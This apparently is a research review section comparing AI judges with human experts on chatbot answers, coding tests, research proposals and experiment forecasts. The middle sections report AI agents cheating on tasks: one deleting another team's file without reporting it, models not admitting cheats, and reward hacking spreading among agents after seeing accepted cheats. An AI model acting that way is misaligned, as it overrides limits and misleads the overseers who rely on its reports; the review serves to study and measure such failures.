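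A second judge from another company is worth having. The three leading judges made largely different mistakes on RuVerBench, with an average overlap of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. Asking the same judge again helps much less. When Yang and colleagues had one small model vote five times on each of a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. They also found that panels of different models gained less than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

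### Correct answers and preferred answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) provide the most direct comparison between judging where one answer is objectively correct and judging where the standard is human preference. In *Reliability without Validity*, they ran 21 judges on three existing benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. One benchmark, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers, many of them on mathematics and coding, labeled by which answer is objectively correct. Another, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labeled by which answer human experts preferred. The table shows how often five of the judges matched the label.

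| Judge | Preferred answers (MT-Bench) | Correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

The strongest judges were more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, which is consistent with the worry, but 14 of the 21 judges were less accurate on those tasks. A weak model can guess which answer people will like without being able to tell which proof is right. So accuracy doesn't always fall as tasks get fuzzier, and a definite answer helps only a judge that can work it out.

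The change over time supports the worry more strongly. Between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), accuracy at identifying correct answers rose by about 15 points, while agreement with expert preferences rose by less than half a point. If this trend continued, AI judges would become excellent at evaluating checkable tasks but barely improve on the rest.

A less worrying explanation is that GPT-4o may already have been close to the human ceiling on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues found plenty of room below that ceiling on one dataset and none on another, so either explanation is possible. Measuring how often two experts agree on these same MT-Bench pairs would distinguish between them.

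Norman and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, that raw agreement badly overstates how good the judges are. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on MT-Bench is 84.9%, but its kappa is only 0.51. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't explain a drop that large. If each of the two answers wins half the time, the expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa should be (0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.70. The 84.9% excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, and the low kappa probably comes largely from those pairs. If so, the judges' main weakness is recognising when two answers are equally good, which is a fairly mild problem when comparing chatbots but a serious one when a funder has to choose between close proposals.

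A judge's good result on one kind of task is also weak evidence of how it will do on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives 14). This is partly because the judges' MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences decide the order. Still, choosing this model to mark mathematics because of its MT-Bench rank would have been a mistake.

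Consistent verdicts don't guarantee accuracy either. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge, 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. But when it judged each pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often.

These figures probably understate what AI judges can now do. All three studies tested models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, to keep the comparison fair. The newest models may well have solved JudgeBench, but we couldn't infer from that whether they had also improved at the fuzzy tasks.

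### How much oversight checkable work needs

Automatic checks can be worse than they look, as the history of a popular coding test shows. The worry is also based on the assumption that people are least needed where such a check exists, but that depends on how good the check is.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a test of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model is given the code and a description of the problem. It then edits the code, and unit tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created this version because the original unit tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. People reviewed the problems to remove such cases.

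They missed many flawed problems. When OpenAI later audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, it found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working code. That comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The best models were then passing about 81%, so faulty tests could explain much of the remaining 19%. An earlier, separate review by Epoch AI called the error rate relatively low, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that roughly 30% of its tasks were flawed.

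The opposite mistake, passing bad code, matters more for oversight because nobody has a reason to look again at code that passed. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that had passed the tests. Because maintainers sometimes reject good work too, the study also included the original human solutions. It covered 95 of the 500 problems and used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

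Unit tests also can't show whether another programmer could maintain the code, so the coding company Cognition built a benchmark to address this. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a change passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would reject it for failing. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading as a mix of hidden tests and a maintainer-written rubric that covers things like style and the project's conventions. Cognition says this grading accepts bad solutions less often than SWE-Bench Pro's, with a false positive rate 81% lower.

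That improvement took a lot of human work. Cognition reports 40 hours for each of 150 tasks, or 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. The standard is also much harder for models to meet. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026. That was the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

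Even a good check can fail if the model works around it. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. An automatic check of free space would have passed the agent's work.

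Cheating rates vary widely. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low figures suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating, so it may not be a permanent problem with checkable work. But even at a rate of 0.8%, someone still has to find the eight runs in every thousand where the model cheated.

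People are also needed to find cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills, and treats the monitor's counts as minimum figures because it may miss cases. The five models tested tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs and didn't always admit it when researchers asked, according to a Chinese press report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute has people check the runs behind its published results. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, and also warns that its tool may have missed some.

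Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else do it. Of those who then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A human supervisor who checked only whether the reviewer was catching cheats would have missed that other agents were learning what to try from the rejected work.

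Mathematics has the best automatic checks. A proof checker is a program that checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms, and its result doesn't depend on how long or persuasive the proof is. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

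A committee of five outside experts still examined the proof and accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). The committee also judged attribution, which proof checkers don't assess. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker also can't determine whether the formal statement it has verified is the one that mathematicians meant. That takes someone who understands both the formal language and the original problem.

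People still have plenty to do on checkable tasks, but their work there covers more cases. They can repair a faulty unit test once and then use it on thousands of programs, and they can usually settle a dispute about it by running the code. The foundation, by contrast, has to judge each new proposal afresh. Checkable work therefore needs less human attention per item, but it still needs people, particularly to check the tests themselves.

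### Faults that nobody thought to plant

REFLECT covers 17 kinds of fault, and a judge that caught all of them could still miss a kind that isn't on the list. Wang and colleagues compared the list with failures that agents had made on their own, without editing, so it isn't arbitrary. But people still had to recognise those failures before they could list them.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deals with a similar problem in tests for cheating, where human inspectors and AI judges can both miss a cheat. Efroni built opportunities to cheat into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Researchers can also use these tasks to test whether a warning against some cheats prevents others it doesn't mention. This is a clever way to study cheats that an agent hasn't been warned about, but it covers only those Efroni thought of.

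The foundation's problem is harder. An editor can delete the control group from a research proposal, and everyone will agree that this makes it worse. It is much harder to change a project worth five years of work into one that isn't, keep the proposal equally well written, and get two annotators to confirm the difference. If annotators could reliably recognize that difference, the foundation would have little need for an AI judge.

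## AI judges compared with experts on advice, professional work and research proposals

Where no answer key exists, researchers usually test an AI judge by how often it agrees with specialists. The result means little unless they also measure how often the specialists agree with one another. AI judges have barely improved since 2024 on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. *MindTailor* (2026) cites figures from the benchmark's creators showing that two people agreed on about 81% of its comparisons when neither called a tie, and on about 63% when ties counted. GPT-4o already matched the experts' preferences 83.2% of the time, which left later judges little room to improve, so the flat trend is poor evidence that AI judges are stuck on tasks without an answer key.

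### Advice and professional work

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), an early study of expert advice, GPT-4 and specialists in dietetics and mental health chose between the same pairs of AI answers. GPT-4 agreed with the specialists 60–68% of the time, while the specialists agreed with one another 72–75% of the time. That put GPT-4 about three-fifths of the way from chance to the specialists' level.

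Lay users agreed with GPT-4 76–80% of the time, more often than the specialists did. This is a bad sign in a judge of advice. People go to a dietitian because they can't tell good dietary advice from bad, so they need a judge that can make that distinction for them.

More recent figures look better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts 66–96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Differences between the tasks explain some of the range. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88 when it assessed the quality of medical images, but did worse on questions about mental health. The figures also depend on how agreement is counted. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. The first measure is very lenient, because the more the experts disagree, the easier it is to agree with one of them.

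AI judges can also identify the best system but get most of the rest of the ranking wrong. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had medical specialists and AI judges make the same comparisons between AI systems' answers to real clinical questions. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best. The study compared their full rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, which corresponds to putting about 73% of the pairs in the specialists' order. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.27 and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.20, partly because GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers even though the study had hidden who wrote them. A panel of AI judges scored −0.07.

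*LitReview Arena* (2026) tested whether differences in taste explain low agreement between AI judges and experts on AI-written literature reviews. Experts agreed with each other 86% of the time about overall usefulness, so taste can't explain much there. Two AI judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those where their agreement with the experts was low. This is probably because both rewarded fluent, well-formatted text and gave too little weight to whether the cited papers supported the claims.

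*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) provides the cleanest evidence that subjectivity itself makes AI judges less reliable. It had the same five AI judges and three human raters score the same answers to questions about culture, changing only the criterion. On task quality, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, or 88% of the 0.47 between people. On two more subjective criteria, the correlation between people fell to about 0.36, but the correlation between judges and people fell further, to 0.21 and 0.24, or 58% and 66% of the human level. The judges included models as old as GPT-4, so newer ones may do better, but the result fits the worry that AI evaluators are reliable only where human oversight is least needed.

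### A test of research taste

The foundation's problem is closer to the one in *TASTE*, where Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether AI judges prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced safety researchers do. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own, chose 45, and had Opus 4.6 write three new proposals for each, 135 in all.

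Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored these proposals from 1, for a typical AI idea, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time safety researcher. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in two pairs, which discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then check how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had discussed them separately.

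| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Across all comparisons, one researcher's preference barely predicted another's, and discussion alone didn't change that. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when the researcher had discussed the proposals and still felt strongly confident. It rose further when the researcher's two scores were at least two points apart, but fewer than 20 comparisons met all these conditions.

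To get more pairs for the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Often no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal from these outside researchers and checked which was higher. These simulated preferences matched the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, which is the team's estimate of human performance. A more common measure, which requires the same outside researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

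The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the rest scored between 41% and 59%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so nearly all are consistent with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at general agentic work, but scored 51% and 48%.

### Why the models chose differently

One cause is probably fixable. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, contrary to the scoring guide that researchers and models both used. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different questions and 31% on pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points on average. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities, in some cases by as much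 as 25 points on average.

Another cause is that the models weighed a proposal's qualities differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models separately which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and more tractable. The models' judgments of novelty correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences, at 0.36 to 0.51, but were almost unrelated to the models' own choices. The models preferred the proposals they considered more important, and their judgments of importance barely matched the researchers' preferences.

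*JudgeProfile* (2026) found a similar split on everyday requests, such as help with choosing a stand mixer. The majority of people and the majority of AI judges agreed in 54 of 55 comparisons of particular attributes, but in only 13 of 22 cases on which answer was better overall. Most of the cases were contested, so 13 out of 22 is not a typical rate. Still, both studies suggest that the foundation could sensibly ask an AI judge which proposals are new and how they differ, and decide for itself how much to value novelty.

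Showing the models examples of the researchers' scores and comments helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about individual researchers, for instance that one rarely gave a 4 and disliked projects that depended on synthetic data. Such rules might predict that researcher's next score, but they are a poor basis for judging an unfamiliar kind of proposal.

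### Were the researchers really better?

The gap between 77% and 60% is uncertain, partly because four proposals each appear in ten of the 92 pairs. Without them, 52 pairs remain, on which the human estimate falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance. One researcher supplied the correct answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, and three supplied 79, so the benchmark largely measures how well others can predict three people's preferences.

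The filters also favour people. Baig and colleagues justified them by showing that they raised agreement between researchers. That makes sense for building a clear test, but it means that the 77% measures human performance on pairs that people find relatively clear. The foundation's reviewers would have to judge all the proposals, including those on which two researchers agree about as often as they would by chance.

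In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. A co-author replied that letting a model reason for longer was a fairer equivalent than having models talk to each other. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% between its lowest and highest effort settings. But the co-author conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgments. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

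When a researcher is confident that two proposals differ greatly in quality, other researchers would probably see the difference too, but most AI judges miss it. For ordinary proposals, the study gives little reason to trust either researchers or AI judges.

### Approving flawed proposals

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges can tell if a proposal's planned experiments could test its hypothesis at all. A funder can ask this narrower question before asking which proposal is best. The researchers took submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR from 2022 to 2026, kept those whose reviewers had agreed closely about soundness, and dropped papers with middling scores. An AI model then extracted the plan from each paper without the results. This gave 641 proposals that reviewers had considered sound and 458 they had considered unsound.

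On average, 12 models passed 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they passed only 20% of the unsound proposals and 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals. The stricter instructions mostly raised the threshold for approval without making the judges better at telling good plans from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was a partial exception, because its overall performance improved.

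The conference reviewers had seen the results, which might have influenced their view of the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Only one of these experts judged each proposal, which is too few to measure how well experts agree with one another. But the reported percentages imply that the expert and the conference reviewers agreed on about 260 of the 327 proposals, which allows a rough comparison. The table below treats the expert's verdict as correct, and balanced accuracy is the average of its first two columns.

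| | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reviewers, who saw the results | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4, standard instructions | 73% | 70% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard instructions | 52% | 91% | 72% |
| Average of 12 models, standard instructions | 35% | 91% | 63% |
| Average of 12 models, strict instructions | 85% | 33% | 59% |

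This comparison favors the conference reviewers, because they had read the whole paper and the benchmark excluded papers on which they disagreed. Even so, the best models came within about eight points of them, though the average model did much worse. The two best models made different kinds of mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 rarely rejected a sound proposal, so it might suit a funder who can afford to investigate every promising idea. GPT-5.4 might suit a funder with money for very few projects.

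The models can recognise blatant flaws. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and made the experiments clearly unsuited to the hypothesis, the share that GPT-5.4 approved fell from 77% to 1%. It has trouble with subtler flaws, and even a system that consulted the literature approved about two-thirds of the unsound proposals at its best setting. Memory of the published papers doesn't explain the results, since hiding the names of methods changed them by only about one percentage point.

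So the foundation could reasonably let an AI judge reject proposals with blatant flaws, but it would learn very little from the same judge's approval.

### Choosing between research ideas

AI judges look better in a much larger study. For *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons between AI-generated research proposals. The two proposals in each comparison came from systems that had seen the same titles and abstracts of earlier papers. The researchers didn't know which system had written which proposal, and could choose a winner, call a tie or say both were bad.

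Fourteen AI judges matched the researchers' verdicts on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for guessing. They did worst on feasibility, where only three judges scored above 60% and the best reached 64.6%. This fits the results on soundness, since an infeasible plan can still read well. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ranked only tenth at writing proposals. GPT-5.1 wrote the proposals that researchers liked best but was an average judge at 64.3%, so a developer can't assume that a model that writes good proposals will also recognise them.

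Two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed only 56.8% of the time. Taken at face value, this figure means all 14 AI judges predicted a researcher's verdict better than a second researcher would have.

The 56.8% agreement rate between researchers is probably too low to compare fairly with the AI judges' scores, because of how the study counted ties. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.61 for overall quality. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, so it could not be higher than the raw agreement rate if every mismatch counted in full. The likely explanation is that the 56.8% counts only exact matches, while alpha treats a tie from one researcher and a win from the other as a near miss. The AI judges received half credit when the researcher had called a tie. With the same half credit, the researchers would have scored well above 56.8%, and perhaps above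 the best AI judge. The published figures therefore don't settle whether the judges are better or worse than a second expert.

In small pilots with four experts each, experts agreed with each other at similar rates in biology (54%) and physics (56%). In management research, *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven leading models on research pitches from four tiers of quality, and the models barely beat chance.

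### The case that AI judges already match people

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, they write that in subjective domains, AI judges with good instructions agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. They base this on a short survey of earlier work, mostly from 2023 and 2024 and mostly on chatbot answers and other generated text. In their own results on emotional-support conversations, the correlation between the AI judge and people was about 0.40, lower than the correlation of about 0.45 between people.

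The condition about good instructions matters. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 222 conversations a high score for how badly the AI contradicted its own character, and GPT-5.4 gave 218 of those conversations a low score. The instructions didn't make clear whether a 10 was good or bad, so the two models had apparently used the scale in opposite directions. A funder who saw only the scores might have concluded that the judges disagreed deeply about character.

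Some studies of specialised work support the favourable view of AI judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and an AI judge compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also agreed with the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs.

These results are compatible with the failures on specialist advice and research proposals, partly because the tasks differ. Most people can tell which of two chatbot answers is clearer or more helpful, and models are trained on many such judgments, but far fewer people can tell whether an experiment would distinguish two hypotheses.

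Another reason is who does the rating. GPT-4 might have looked like an excellent judge if the study of diet and mental health advice had recruited only lay users. Its weakness appeared only when specialists made the same comparisons.

The comparison between human raters can also be a low bar. Suppose one report in each pair is really better, and each expert independently spots it 70% of the time. Two experts then agree on

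0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

of the pairs, which happens to be the figure in *The Alien Space of Science*. A judge that was always right would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time. The AI judge's 68% would then be close to the maximum, so it is possible for an AI judge to beat experts in this way. But with only ten pairs of reports, the judge's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The calculation also assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent of one another and of the judge's.

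Averaging the experts' scores can make an AI judge look better than it is. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns about this in a study of emotional support. On the criterion the two experts found hardest, their agreement with each other was only 0.40, while both AI judges' agreement with the experts' average score was at least 0.63. These figures don't show that the judges were better than the experts.

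To see why, suppose each expert's score is the true quality plus a personal error, and that errors vary as much as quality does. The correlation between two experts is then 1/2, or 0.50. Now add an AI judge with errors of the same size. It correlates at 0.50 with either expert alone. Averaging two experts cancels some of their errors and halves the variance of what remains, so the judge's correlation with the average is

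1 / √(2 × 1.5) ≈ 0.58.

The judge seems to beat the experts, although it is exactly as good as one of them. With five experts, the figure would be about 0.65. A fair test compares the AI judge with each expert separately, or measures whether the judge or one expert comes closer to the average of the other experts.

The favourable conclusion therefore holds best for work that ordinary readers can judge. It mostly fails for specialist advice, and the evidence on research proposals is mixed because researchers agree so little with each other.

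### When the experts are wrong

All these studies treat the experts' opinion as the truth, as do many other tests of professional work. Baig and colleagues say that OpenAI's HealthBench and GDPval, which covers a range of economically valuable tasks, rely on experts' rubrics and preferences.

Suppose a panel compares 100 pairs of proposals and picks the better one in 70, with all its members making the same 30 mistakes. An AI judge that copies the panel agrees with it on every pair but is right on only 70. A better judge gets the same 70 right and 20 of the others, so it is right on 90 pairs but agrees with the panel on only 80. A foundation that chose between the judges by how often they agree with the panel would pick the worse one.

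Researchers may well share some preferences of this kind. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the systems that scored well on overall quality nearly always scored well on specificity too. The top systems' proposals had formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans, while the weakest read like abstracts. Detail can reflect careful thought, but a language model can also write a detailed proposal for a bad idea. The researchers saw only the proposals, so their votes can't show which ideas would have worked.

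Human disagreement can at least show where some of the errors are. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work outside the setting where its inventors had tried it. In those cases at least one researcher was probably wrong, and running the experiment could show which. Another 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, and no experiment can determine which weights are correct. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct.

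## AI judgments compared with later results

When two reviewers disagree about whether an experiment will work, running it settles the dispute. Over many disputes, the results also show which reviewer has better judgment. Suppose a foundation's AI judge reads a proposal and gives a 70% chance that the pilot study's main effect will appear again in a larger sample by next June. Nobody can check that forecast today, but next June somebody can score it against the result. After a hundred such forecasts, the foundation would know how good the judge is at making them, whatever the experts think of it.

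The AI judge has to commit to a number and a definition of success before the result is known. Somebody also has to find out what happens to the ideas the judge rejected, which is usually the expensive part.

### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas for projects on language models. They randomly assigned each one an idea from either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote it up as a short paper. Experts had already scored the ideas as written proposals, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

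| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but when each idea is counted once, the difference could easily be due to chance.

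The effectiveness scores are the most informative, because reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, while reviewers of the projects could look at the results. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since trying an idea doesn't make it less original. Perhaps the details of a finished project made it easier to see how ordinary the idea was, or perhaps disappointing results led reviewers to lower their other scores.

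Human experts overrated the AI ideas. An AI judge trained on their proposal scores would have learned to prefer the AI ideas by about 0.8 points overall, and more such scores would not have corrected this preference. The experts' early scores were only weakly correlated with the later ones in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

At the rates Si and colleagues paid, wages, bonuses and review fees for 43 results came to roughly $120,000, excluding computing costs. The projects were chosen to fit into three months.

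### Small experiments that all run

Kanke had six AI models forecast and rank their own experiments before any experiment ran. Keeping the experiments small and having AI models do all the work reduced the cost to between $3 and $5 per experiment. The models started from seven papers on language models, chosen because they were first made public in August or September 2026 and so would have little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, each model proposed and ranked five experiments on its own and another five as a team of copies. Each experiment could use up to 45 minutes of computing on one specialised chip.

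About 37% of the results passed their thresholds. The models predicted which results would pass somewhat better than always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers, with an average Brier score of 0.192 compared with 0.240.

Part of that advantage may have little to do with research judgment. The models set their own thresholds, and some were much stricter than others. GPT-6 Astra's experiments passed 20% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1's passed 55%. If every model had always forecast its own actual pass rate, the average score would have been about 0.22, which would account for nearly half of the improvement. GPT-6 Luna would have done better by always forecasting its pass rate of 29%, scoring about 0.21 instead of 0.251.

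Designing an experiment didn't seem to help a model forecast its result either. Kanke gave a fresh copy of each model the paper and the descriptions of the five experiments, but not the paper's code, the literature search or the original model's reasoning. The copies' forecasts were about as accurate as the originals', with a difference in Brier score of 0.006 and a 95% confidence interval that included zero. An average of the six copies' forecasts scored 0.179, better than the models that had proposed the experiments. However, the descriptions had to be complete enough for another model to carry out the experiments, so the designers may have known little that the copies didn't.

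Passing a threshold also doesn't make an experiment a success. Models proposed four experiments testing whether a language model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three experiments passed with a threshold of a five-percentage-point difference, while the fourth failed with a threshold of eight. Half of all the sound experiments that failed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, mostly against their hypotheses. A model could earn an excellent Brier score by proposing only experiments with obvious results, but a funder would learn nothing from running them.

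The rankings are closer to the choice that a funder makes. In 38% of cases, a model's top choice was the experiment that AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking whichever experiment the model had written first worked about as well. The top choice's measured advantage over that method was 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The fresh copy's top choice also did about as well.

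The models seem to have favoured safe experiments. They tended to write down the obvious ones first. Kanke had the six models list obvious follow-ups from the paper alone, and these lists included 61% of the experiments written first, compared with 35% of those written last. Nearly half of the models' first choices were also the first experiments they wrote. First choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and last choices 29%. When models ranked experiments as outside judges, their top pick was an unobvious experiment that went beyond the paper less often than a random pick would have been. A foundation that used such a judge to cut a long list would lose some of its more original proposals.

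The AI auditors judged 194 of the models' 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way that AI reviewers thought few researchers would list. But the ideas overlapped a good deal. For one paper, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, all listed the same check first.

The study's main weakness is that models supplied every quality label. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested, and all three saw the results before they judged an experiment's value. They gave higher ranks to sound experiments that had passed, mostly because those gave clearer evidence, so a model that put safe experiments first would have matched them more often. The study had no human comparison, so a researcher might have done better or worse than 38%. The share of experiments the auditors judged unsound also varied with the model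 that ran them, from 18% for Claude Opus 5.5 to only 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Research with a running score

*TasteVal* compares models with 24 human experts on eight tasks in AI development, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The experts and models only decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Claude Opus 4.8 did the programming for everyone, so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

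The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat the best expert. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a person. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

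A model that chooses experiments well on these tasks has part of what researchers call taste. But the tasks came with a score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute, so the models got quick feedback on whether an idea had worked. The worry about AI evaluators is about work that has no such score.

The researchers tested this by hiding the score on four of the tasks. They told the models that a score existed but not how it was computed.

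| Multiplier on the same four tasks | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Without the score, both models lost at least half of their efficiency. This fits the worry, but with only four tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The experts always had the score, and presumably they would also have done worse without it.

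From the older model to the newer, however, the multiplier rose eightfold with the score visible and about ninefold with it hidden. If AI were improving only where it gets quick feedback, the gain with the score hidden should have been much smaller. Four tasks and two models are too few to settle the matter, and even a hidden score is a definite target, which a foundation choosing between research programmes doesn't have. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence on whether the gap is growing, and it shows no sign of growth.

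Models were less impressive at predicting results. *TasteVal* tested this on 1,173 experiments, measuring each prediction's error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.61, and noise made an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The best models had closed about half of the gap between those two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it in about 2030. A model can apparently be very good at making progress by trial and error but mediocre at predicting results, which a funder has to do when choosing before any trial.

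The experts were also better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

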